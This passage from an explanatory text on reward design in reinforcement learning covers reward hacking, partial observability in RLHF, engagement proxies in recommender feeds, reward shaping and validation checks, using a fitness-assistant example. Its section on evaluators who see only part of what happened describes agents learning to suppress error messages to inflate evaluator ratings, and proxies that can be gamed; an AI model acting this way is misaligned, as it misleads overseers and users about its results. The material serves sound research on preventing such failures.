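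Finally, a measurement leaves things out, as the wristband leaves out mood, and it can improve when health does not. For example, beta blockers, a common heart medicine, lower resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes profit, visits and likes, so a reward can be fully grounded and still be a poor proxy.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

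Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could make things worse by the true goal. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the goal and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

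A proxy reward is *unhackable* if it never ranks one policy above another that is better under the true reward. It may rank the two as equal, so a reward that gives every policy the same return is unhackable but useless. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward *trivial*.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves its main theorem for *stochastic* policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities. Over the set of all such policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, so a proxy that is merely simpler or coarser than the goal does not qualify.

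In the fitness assistant example, suppose that health improves by 1 point for every thousand extra steps and 2 points for every extra hour of sleep. Each day the assistant can suggest a walk, which adds three thousand steps (3 points), suggest an early bedtime, which adds an hour of sleep (2 points), or leave the user alone (0 points). The designer measures both signals correctly but gives an hour of sleep only 1 point, so the proxy values are 3, 1 and 0, which still rank the three actions correctly.

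A policy that suggests an early bedtime every day earns 2 points a day under the goal and 1 under the proxy. A policy that suggests a walk on a random half of the days, and nothing on the others, earns 1.5 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, although the first is better for the user. The same reversal occurs whenever the probability of a walk is between one third and two thirds. If the designer gives sleep a weight of $w$, this range runs from $w/3$ to $2/3$, and it disappears only when $w$ reaches 2, the true value.

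The general proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Stochastic policies can vary those frequencies smoothly. Unless two rewards trade the frequencies off at the same rates, some small change in policy raises one return and lowers the other.

The problem remains even when only good policies are considered. In the example, a policy that suggests a walk 90 percent of the time and an early bedtime otherwise earns 2.9 under the goal and 2.8 under the proxy. A policy that suggests a walk 95 percent of the time and nothing otherwise earns 2.85 under both, so the order of the two policies is again reversed under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

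A finite set of policies is different. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any goal and any finite set whose policies do not all behave alike, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the goal does. In the fitness example, a smaller set gives the designer more room for error:

| Policies available to the assistant | Weights for an hour of sleep that never reverse the order |
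|---|---|
| The same suggestion every day | 0 to 3 |
| Any fixed weekly timetable | 1.8 to about 2.14 |
| Any probabilities of the three actions | Exactly 2 |

The limits in the middle row come from particular timetables. Three walks a week are worth 9 points and five early nights are worth 10, so a weight below 1.8 reverses their order. Five walks are worth 15 and seven early nights 14, so a weight above about 2.14 reverses that pair. The theorem guarantees that a safe weight exists, but not that the designer has chosen one. A designer who cannot observe health does not know which weights are safe.

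A hackable proxy does not always lead to reward hacking. Under both rewards in the example, the best policy is a walk every day, so an agent trained until it found the best policy would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a proxy for dishwashing is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no agent is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They note that a more worrying pattern, in which the true return first rises with the proxy and then collapses, has occurred in experiments. They advise limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the trained policy before deployment.

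### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluators see everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when evaluators see only part of it, for example because an assistant has browsed websites or run commands in the background.

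Let $G$ be the true return of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return that the evaluator expects after seeing a partial record. Standard RLHF trains the agent to maximise the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, relative to a policy that is best under the true return:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the agent's runs by more on average, and the agent's average $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher.
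- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the agent's runs by less on average, but the true return is lower.

They illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator reads a log. Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, and making no attempt is worth 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is only 10 percent likely values the empty log at $0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5$. This is better than −1, so the agent learns to hide its errors. If the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than 20 percent likely, showing the error would earn more.

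Overjustification occurs when the evaluator is too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long, detailed log, which the user dislikes. Suppose a quiet success is worth 10, a success with the long log 8, and no attempt 0. An evaluator who sees no message and thinks success is 60 percent likely values the quiet run at 6. The agent therefore earns more by producing the long log, although the user would have been better off without it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting with an adviser describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

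A fitness assistant could inflate its results by never asking about knee pain, if the coach who reviews its records assumes the knee is fine when they don't mention pain. It could overjustify by asking the user to log every meal and stretch so that the coach can see how much the assistant is doing.

Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not under the true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is optimal under the true return but not under RLHF. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, because the definitions refer only to the evaluator's errors and the returns.

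One remedy is to model what the evaluator believes when they see each record. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, standard RLHF always learned the wrong policy, while a version given a model of the evaluator's beliefs learned the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback contained too little information to determine the answer. In that test, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases. A learner could assign a huge value to success with suppressed errors without contradicting the feedback.

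When the feedback does determine the return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, and people don't hold a probability for every possible state of a computer, let alone of a body. Giving the evaluator more information is simpler when possible. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive, fully informed evaluations with many cheap ones.

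An evaluator can see an agent's entire output and still be unable to tell whether it meets the goal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of an agent rewarded for original pictures by an evaluator that cannot detect copying. A copy gets the same reward as an equally good original and is easier to make, so training favours copying. A more capable evaluator may not solve this, because the agent needs to find only one obscure picture to copy, while the evaluator would have to check every picture the agent might have seen. Penalising pictures that look copied could teach the agent to alter its copies until nobody recognises them.

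The evaluator needs to know how the agent made the picture, either from a record of the images the agent used or by questioning the agent in a way that reliably brings out what it knows. Lang and colleagues call the second approach an unsolved problem.

### Clicks and what users say they want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, have used unintended feedback as a reward on a huge scale. Few users rate what they see, but they all click, scroll or linger. These signals are grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense because they record what users did after a recommendation.

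These signals are also ambiguous. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian et al., 2022) cites a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15 percent of the time. In another study it cites, older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones. Designers usually combine several signals by hand. One version of Facebook's formula gave an emoji reaction, which could mean love or anger, five times the weight of a like.

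*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

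Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger than recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisanship and hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Users felt worse about the other side after reading them. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, even though Twitter's experiments had shown that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. Comparing the ranked tweets with recent ones separates the effect of the ranking from users' choices about whom to follow.

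Predicting users' behaviour more accurately does not necessarily bring a system closer to what they value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the main feed of X, formerly Twitter. According to Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*, they found that the feed drifts further from users' stated values as the algorithm gets better at predicting their behaviour. The algorithm gives particular weight to replies, and people often reply to posts they hate.

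One alternative to measuring engagement is to ask people what they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by users' stated preferences, the new ranking was less angry, partisan and hostile, but it may have shown users more of what they already agreed with. Stated preference is therefore also a proxy if the goal includes a well-informed public. Another option is to keep engagement as the objective and correct its known side effects. Northwestern (2026) reports a test of a feed that ranked down very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic. The feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and users enjoyed the platform as much as before.

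### Inferring satisfaction from feedback with no fixed meaning

*Interaction-grounded learning* treats satisfaction as a hidden reward to be inferred from each person's feedback. The system observes a user $x$, takes an action $a$ and receives feedback $y$, such as a click or a comment. It never observes the reward $r$, which in the simplest version is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 otherwise. Maghakian and colleagues developed a version in which the same feedback can mean different things from different users.

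Some assumptions are unavoidable, because nothing in the feedback itself distinguishes "satisfied" from "dissatisfied". Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, rely on three main ones:

- A given user expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever the action was. Formally, $y$ is independent of $a$ once $x$ and $r$ are known.
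- The feedback and the user's identity together determine the reward exactly, and the system's models are flexible enough to represent the true relationship.
- Satisfaction is rare under random actions, but each user has at least one action that is likely enough to satisfy them.

The system first takes random actions and learns to guess, from the user and the feedback, which action it had taken. Let $f(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ satisfies user $x$, and let $K$ be the number of actions. The probability of each action given the feedback is then

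$$P(a \mid x, y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f(x,a)}{\sum_{a'} f(x,a')} & \text{if } y \text{ means } r = 1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1 - f(x,a)}{K - \sum_{a'} f(x,a')} & \text{if } y \text{ means } r = 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the fitness assistant has five suggestions and only an evening walk satisfies a certain user, who grumbles when satisfied and sends a polite thumbs-up otherwise. Whenever the user grumbles, the suggestion was the walk, so its probability given the feedback is 1. After a thumbs-up, each of the other four has a probability of one quarter. Since satisfaction is rare, the feedback that points to fewer actions must signal it, so the assistant learns that grumbling means success. For a user with the opposite habits, it learns the opposite. However, if a user liked four of the five suggestions, the method would interpret the feedback backwards and pursue the one they disliked.

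Strong dislike can be as rare as satisfaction. When Maghakian and colleagues used two hidden states on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, the method sometimes maximised obviously negative feedback. Dislikes were 34 percent higher than under the service's hand-made reward. The researchers then added a third state for indifference and specified that one signal, a dislike, was definitely negative. The revised method roughly matched the hand-made reward. The paper's discussion says that it did better, but the 95 percent intervals for clicks, likes and dislikes all include no difference. The method had a clearer advantage over a reward based only on clicks. On a common scale, dislikes were 0.92 for the three-state method and 1.31 for the click reward, and the three-state method also got slightly more clicks. True satisfaction was not available for comparison.

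Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the first guarantee for personalised feedback, a bound on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss per round shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. They also replace the sharp cut-off between reward 0 and reward 1 with a gradual one, because a small error in the estimated probabilities could otherwise reverse the inferred reward. In one test, the system had to name handwritten digits. It was shown a picture of the next digit after a correct answer and of the previous digit after a wrong one. It reached 90.3 percent accuracy without seeing a correct label.

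*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks with several steps and feedback only at the end. Regret now grows as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average regret takes about sixteen times as many rounds. In a simulation where feedback had the opposite meaning in 30 percent of cases, the system approached an average reward of 0.70, against a maximum of 0.729. On two-turn restaurant and film booking dialogues it reached 0.95 out of 1, although a language model had written the wrong answers that the system had to avoid. In a dead end, where every action leads to the same result, the designer still has to assign that result a reward, because feedback cannot show how bad it is.

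The assumption of consistent feedback is doubtful for exercise. A user who grumbles after every hard run and smiles after every rest day is reacting partly to the activity, whether or not they are glad to have done it. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on content in this way, and that the problem becomes intractable if this dependence is unlimited. Even if the assistant interpreted the feedback perfectly, it would learn only whether the user was satisfied, and a user who enjoys rest days and dislikes running can be satisfied all year while becoming less fit.

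## Writing a reward by hand and testing it before training

After choosing what to measure, the designer of the fitness assistant has to write a formula that turns the measurements into a reward. Many designers write a first version, train an agent on it, and change the formula until the agent behaves well. Knox, in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, concedes that the field has no established best practices, but sketches a procedure that does most of the work before training. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give a more formal version of some of its steps. Together they suggest this order:

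1. List the outcomes that matter.
2. Rank some example results from best to worst.
3. Assign values to the outcomes so that the reward gives the same ranking.
4. If the agent needs guidance to learn, write it as a separate formula.
5. Test the reward on more examples, including gambles.
6. Train the agent.

For the first step, Shi and Knox recommend asking why each item on the list matters. A driver wants to avoid traffic and roadworks to keep the trip short, so trip time can replace both items. A fitness user who asks for 10,000 steps a day may want to climb stairs without getting out of breath, and the assistant could measure this by the user's heart rate after a climb.

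Shi and Knox also give an algorithm that finds the least burdensome set of measurements. It can drop a measurement if the reward already includes all of its causes. If tiredness depends only on sleep and training load, for example, the designer can measure those two and spare the user a daily questionnaire. But the designer has to know all the causes, and a user who is tired because of anaemia would get no help. Replacing a result with its causes is also in tension with Knox's own advice to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them.

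### Putting values on outcomes

A correct ranking can still hide a dangerous reward. Suppose a self-driving car gets 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −20 for crashing. These values put the three outcomes in the right order. If the car crashes with probability $p$ when it sets off, its expected return is

$$10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p,$$

which is above zero whenever $p$ is below one third. An agent trained on this reward would therefore set off even if it expected to crash on three trips out of ten.

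To avoid this, the designer can decide on the highest acceptable risk and solve for the penalty $C$ at which driving and parking are equally good:

$$10(1-p) - Cp = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = \frac{10(1-p)}{p}$$

Tolerating one crash in a million trips requires a penalty of 9,999,990, or about ten million.

Penalties this large can shrink in training because some learning algorithms *clip* rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox's slides give the example of a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1, and driving has a higher expected reward than parking whenever the risk of a collision is below one half.

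*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests expressing every outcome in money instead of inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 to the passenger and fatal crashes are the only cost, the trip is worthwhile as long as the risk of death is below about one in 1.16 million. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late.

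For everyday trade-offs, Shi and Knox ask people to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Suppose a thousand steps are worth 1 point, and the designer knows only that an hour of sleep is worth between 0 and 4. Asking whether the user would rather have an extra hour of sleep or 2,000 extra steps halves that range, and seven such questions narrow it to a width of about 0.03. With more outcomes, each answer rules out some of the possible combinations of weights, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of outcomes.

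The method skips any question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the method can't detect a mistake. If the user answers the first question wrongly, the method rules out the true weight and never returns to it. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unclear how often this would happen with real users.

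### Adding guidance without changing the goal

Suppose the user wants to finish a 10-kilometre race in October. A *sparse* reward gives 1 on the day the user finishes the race and 0 on every other day. It expresses the goal exactly, but an assistant that starts with random suggestions may never receive the 1, and then it has nothing to learn from. A *dense* reward gives frequent feedback, such as 1 point whenever the user's longest weekly run grows by a kilometre. Adding rewards of this kind to help an agent learn is called *reward shaping*.

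The assistant can collect this bonus repeatedly by letting the user's longest run fall from 4 kilometres to 3, which carries no penalty, and then building it back up to 4 for another point. Doing this every two weeks earns 26 points a year, while building up steadily from 3 kilometres to 10 and finishing the race earns only 8. Knox describes the same fault in a simple grid, where an agent that gets a point for each move towards the goal can earn more by stepping back and forth than by reaching it.

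In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that removes the incentive to loop. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, such as the user's longest recent run in kilometres. When the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used for the main reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 3 kilometres to 4 earns 0.96, and falling back to 3 costs 1.03. After discounting the second week, the loop earns −0.06 in total, exactly as much as staying at 3 kilometres for two weeks.

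The same cancellation happens over any sequence of states, because each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent's choices can't affect that. The shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that the shaping also preserves the order of all other options, including gambles, provided they share the same distribution of starting states.

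If training runs stop after $T$ steps, a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and the agent can gain by ending in a state with a high potential. Setting the potential of every final state to zero prevents this. The guarantee also doesn't cover learning speed, which a misleading potential can reduce. Another option is to phase out the shaping during training so that the agent finishes on the unshaped reward.

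### Eight checks, and what they found in driving research

Knox and colleagues wrote eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward without knowing which learning algorithm will use it. The table applies them to the fitness assistant.

| Check | How a fitness reward could fail |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The assistant earns points whenever the user accepts a suggestion |
| Wrong order of preference | A year with a serious injury scores higher than a year of ordinary walking |
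| Wrong risk tolerance | A slightly faster race justifies a one-in-ten chance of injury |
| Learnable loophole | The assistant earns points for restoring fitness that it let the user lose |
| Missing outcome | Sleep has no effect on the score |
| Redundant outcomes | Steps and distance walked both earn points |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the weights until one algorithm did well |
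| Incomplete description | The designer never wrote down the discount factor |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. The other four only give warnings.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Thirteen of the 19 shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding the car for staying in the middle of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came from a paper that separated the guidance from the goal or discussed a guarantee like the one above. One team reported that its car missed the best racing line because the reward kept it in the centre of the track.

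Knox and colleagues could use the reward functions from nine papers to compare the returns of a car that stays parked and one that crashes halfway to its destination. The car that crashes had the higher return in seven of them. One of these reward functions gives up to 1 point per step for speed and deducts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed earn more than a crash deducts.

The two remaining rewards put parking above a certain crash, but that does not determine how much crash risk they allow. One gives 1 for crossing a junction and −10 for a collision. Ignoring its small charge for time, crossing is worthwhile at any crash risk below one in 11. To compare such rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues found the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and parking have the same expected return, and converted it to a distance:

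$$\text{kilometres per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{length of a trip}$$

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the one half represents the trip that ends in a crash halfway. For the car with rewards of 10, 0 and −20, $p$ is two thirds. If its trips are 10 kilometres long, driving has the higher return when the car covers more than 25 kilometres per crash.

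None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as those drivers have them. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but the gap is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures.

A designer might defend a low crash penalty by arguing that an untrained policy crashes so often that a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training. Both approaches still require the designer to write down the true value, which these papers with low penalties omit.

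A seemingly harmless measure can fail the checks. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. Under this reward, a service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would prefer the second service for their own commutes.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, found no other framework for validating rewards. It notes that the checks are hard to apply by hand in complex settings, because a designer cannot go through every behaviour a reward might encourage.

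### How experts tune rewards

Eight of the driving teams described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues tested the consequences in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

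The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. When they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again, the two rankings were barely related, so a reward that worked well under one setting did not reliably work well under another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12 after changing the discount factor and 0.11 after changing the learning rate. One reward function kept agents fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 with 0.99.

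When Booth and colleagues compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions, the correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance differences between runs, because they averaged only ten runs per function. But when they repeated the most extreme comparisons of discount factors and learning rates with 1,000 runs, the differences remained.

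Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same world. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, which gives 1 for each step in which the agent is fed. Even so, 97 percent of the participants added shaping.

Of the 30 final reward functions, 53 percent failed to express the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most participants had rated how good each situation was without working out what an agent would earn over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An agent that maximises the total under this function stays at the water and drinks forever, because it can earn up to 0.3 a step there. In the smaller grid, the food can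 be nine steps from the water. An agent that leaves the water becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, so it has hardly begun to eat before it faces nine steps back at −1 each.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, Booth and colleagues judged that 15 (68 percent) had *overfitted*, or tuned the reward to one particular learning set-up. One participant tried a reward that gave about 138,000 fed steps with a standard algorithm, then submitted one that gave about 1,000. However, Booth and colleagues used a broad test. They counted a participant as overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one on any of three algorithms by 20,000 steps, or 2 percent of the million training steps. The evidence that experts write invalid rewards is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many overfit, although both come from a single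 toy problem.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to state the problem and another, the shaped reward, to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the shaped reward freely and judge every agent by the first. Knox adds in his slides that plotting the returns from both during training shows when an agent is improving only on the shaped reward.

### Tools that help the designer

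Tuning is difficult partly because a change that fixes one situation often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. For the fitness assistant, the environments might be an ordinary week, a holiday and a week with a sore knee. Software then combines the rewards, treating each as evidence about a single underlying reward.

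Ratner and colleagues tested the idea with 30 people on a grid navigation task and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. The method took participants 51.4 percent less time on average than writing one reward for all environments at once, and they rated it 84.6 percent easier. In new environments, the robot's shortfall from the best possible reward was 69.8 percent smaller.

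These gains depended on how the problem was divided among environments. In further tests, the method did best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five present, each environment was as hard as the whole problem, and the advantage largely disappeared. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants also saw the desired path and only had to reproduce it, whereas the designer of a fitness assistant has no example of a correct year of coaching to copy.

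*Tiered rewards* avoid much of the tuning. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, consider tasks where an agent should reach goal states and avoid obstacles, and where a run ends at either. They call one policy better than another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a difference somewhere. The agent will never settle for a policy that another one beats in this sense if the rewards satisfy

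$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{ordinary}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term is the return from moving among ordinary states forever. The designer must sort the states into tiers but does not need to know how likely any action is to succeed.

Ranking the rewards for obstacles, ordinary steps and goals correctly does not guarantee a good policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions with obstacles lowest and goals highest, and 90.5 percent of them led to a policy that another policy outperformed. One of their examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary step and 0 for the goal. Two ordinary steps carry a larger total penalty than one step into lava, so the agent has little reason to avoid the lava.

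The rule does not determine how much risk a goal justifies, because it does not compare a policy that is more likely to reach the goal with one that is less likely to hit an obstacle. The car's rewards of −20, 0 and 10 satisfy the inequality, yet a policy that maximises them would still drive at a crash risk of 30 percent. A tiered reward therefore also needs to be checked with the crash calculation.

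Specification languages let the designer describe the task in something close to ordinary language. *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) presents one from Microsoft with five commands: reach, drive, avoid, minimize and maximize. "Drive" means bringing a quantity into a range and keeping it there. Software translates the commands into *temporal logic*, a formal notation for conditions such as "eventually" and "always". It then builds a small state machine that tracks which part of the task the agent has completed, and uses that progress to calculate a dense reward.

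The reward measures the margin by which the agent meets each condition. If resting heart rate should be below 60 and the user's is 55, the score is 5. If sleep should be above 7 hours and the user gets 7.5, the score is 0.5. For two conditions joined by "and", the software takes the lower score, here 0.5. Lowering the heart rate further then earns nothing, a weakness that Zhao and Campos acknowledge. The designer sets no explicit weights, but the units act as weights, since missing half an hour of sleep counts the same as exceeding the heart rate limit by half a beat per minute.

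In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare temporal logic with other ways of stating objectives, including *reward machines*, which switch between reward functions as the agent completes parts of a task. They show that several of these methods can each express tasks that the others cannot, and that no method both expresses the widest range of tasks and is easy to train with.

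Whatever method produced the reward, the designer can measure how well it agrees with a person's judgement before training anything. Earlier measures often compared the reward with a known correct one, which a designer rarely has. Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 paper introduces the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which needs only a person's ranking of example runs:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

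Here $P$ counts the pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In one of their examples, a car gets a reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above parking under this reward, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward ranking matches people's preferences for the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

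Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose from pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent of the time with it. The ranking of example runs came from the task's own score, so it was probably more consistent than a person's would be.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test in which eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. Everyone could see the return for each example run, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63 percent of attempts, against 20 percent for the other five. The six also reported a 30 percent lower workload, but they still revised their weights 44 times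 on average, compared with 50 for the others. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The coefficient also depends on which examples the designer includes, and it gives every disagreement the same weight. In the car example, the only pair in the wrong order concerns crash risk. If the designer had compared only arriving, parking and crashing, the same reward would have scored a perfect 1.

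## Inferring the objective from what people do and choose

The methods so far require someone to state the goal directly, as weights, tests or a ranking. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal from a person's behaviour by looking for a reward that would explain their actions. For the fitness assistant, the evidence might be a record of the user's mornings, including the weather, how long they had slept and whether they went for a run.

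An assistant that only copied what the user did on those mornings would leave the user's year unchanged. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that researchers often prefer to learn a reward when the agent has to outperform the person or act in new environments.

### Fitting a reward to behaviour

The designer first records demonstrations, which are sequences of states and the actions the person took in them. Next, the designer assumes a rule that connects the person's reward to their choices. The most common one is *noisy rationality*, under which people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

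$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\beta}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return the person can expect if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and act as well as possible afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. As it approaches 0, the person always picks the best action, and as it grows, their choices become random.

Finally, an algorithm searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. The reward is often a weighted sum of features such as steps and sleep, so the search adjusts the weights. The search can be slow because $Q$ depends on the future, so the algorithm has to work out the best plan under each candidate reward before comparing that reward with the data.

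Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the user runs on nine mornings out of ten and stays in bed on the tenth. The formula matches this behaviour when the value of running exceeds the value of staying in bed by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If $\beta$ is 2, the same mornings imply a difference of 4.4. Uncertainty about $\beta$ is often harmless. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that, in a simplified setting where one choice does not affect the next, a wrong $\beta$ multiplies all the fitted weights by the same factor, so the best action stays the same.

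Other differences between rewards also have no effect on behaviour. The potential-based shaping described in the previous section lowers the value of every action in a state $s$ by the same amount, the potential $\Phi(s)$. That amount cancels in the formula, so no demonstration can reveal whether the user's reward includes the shaping. The data may also be too narrow. Observing a user who has never lived near a pool doesn't reveal how much they would enjoy swimming, though observing them somewhere with a pool would help.

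### Separating goals from mistakes

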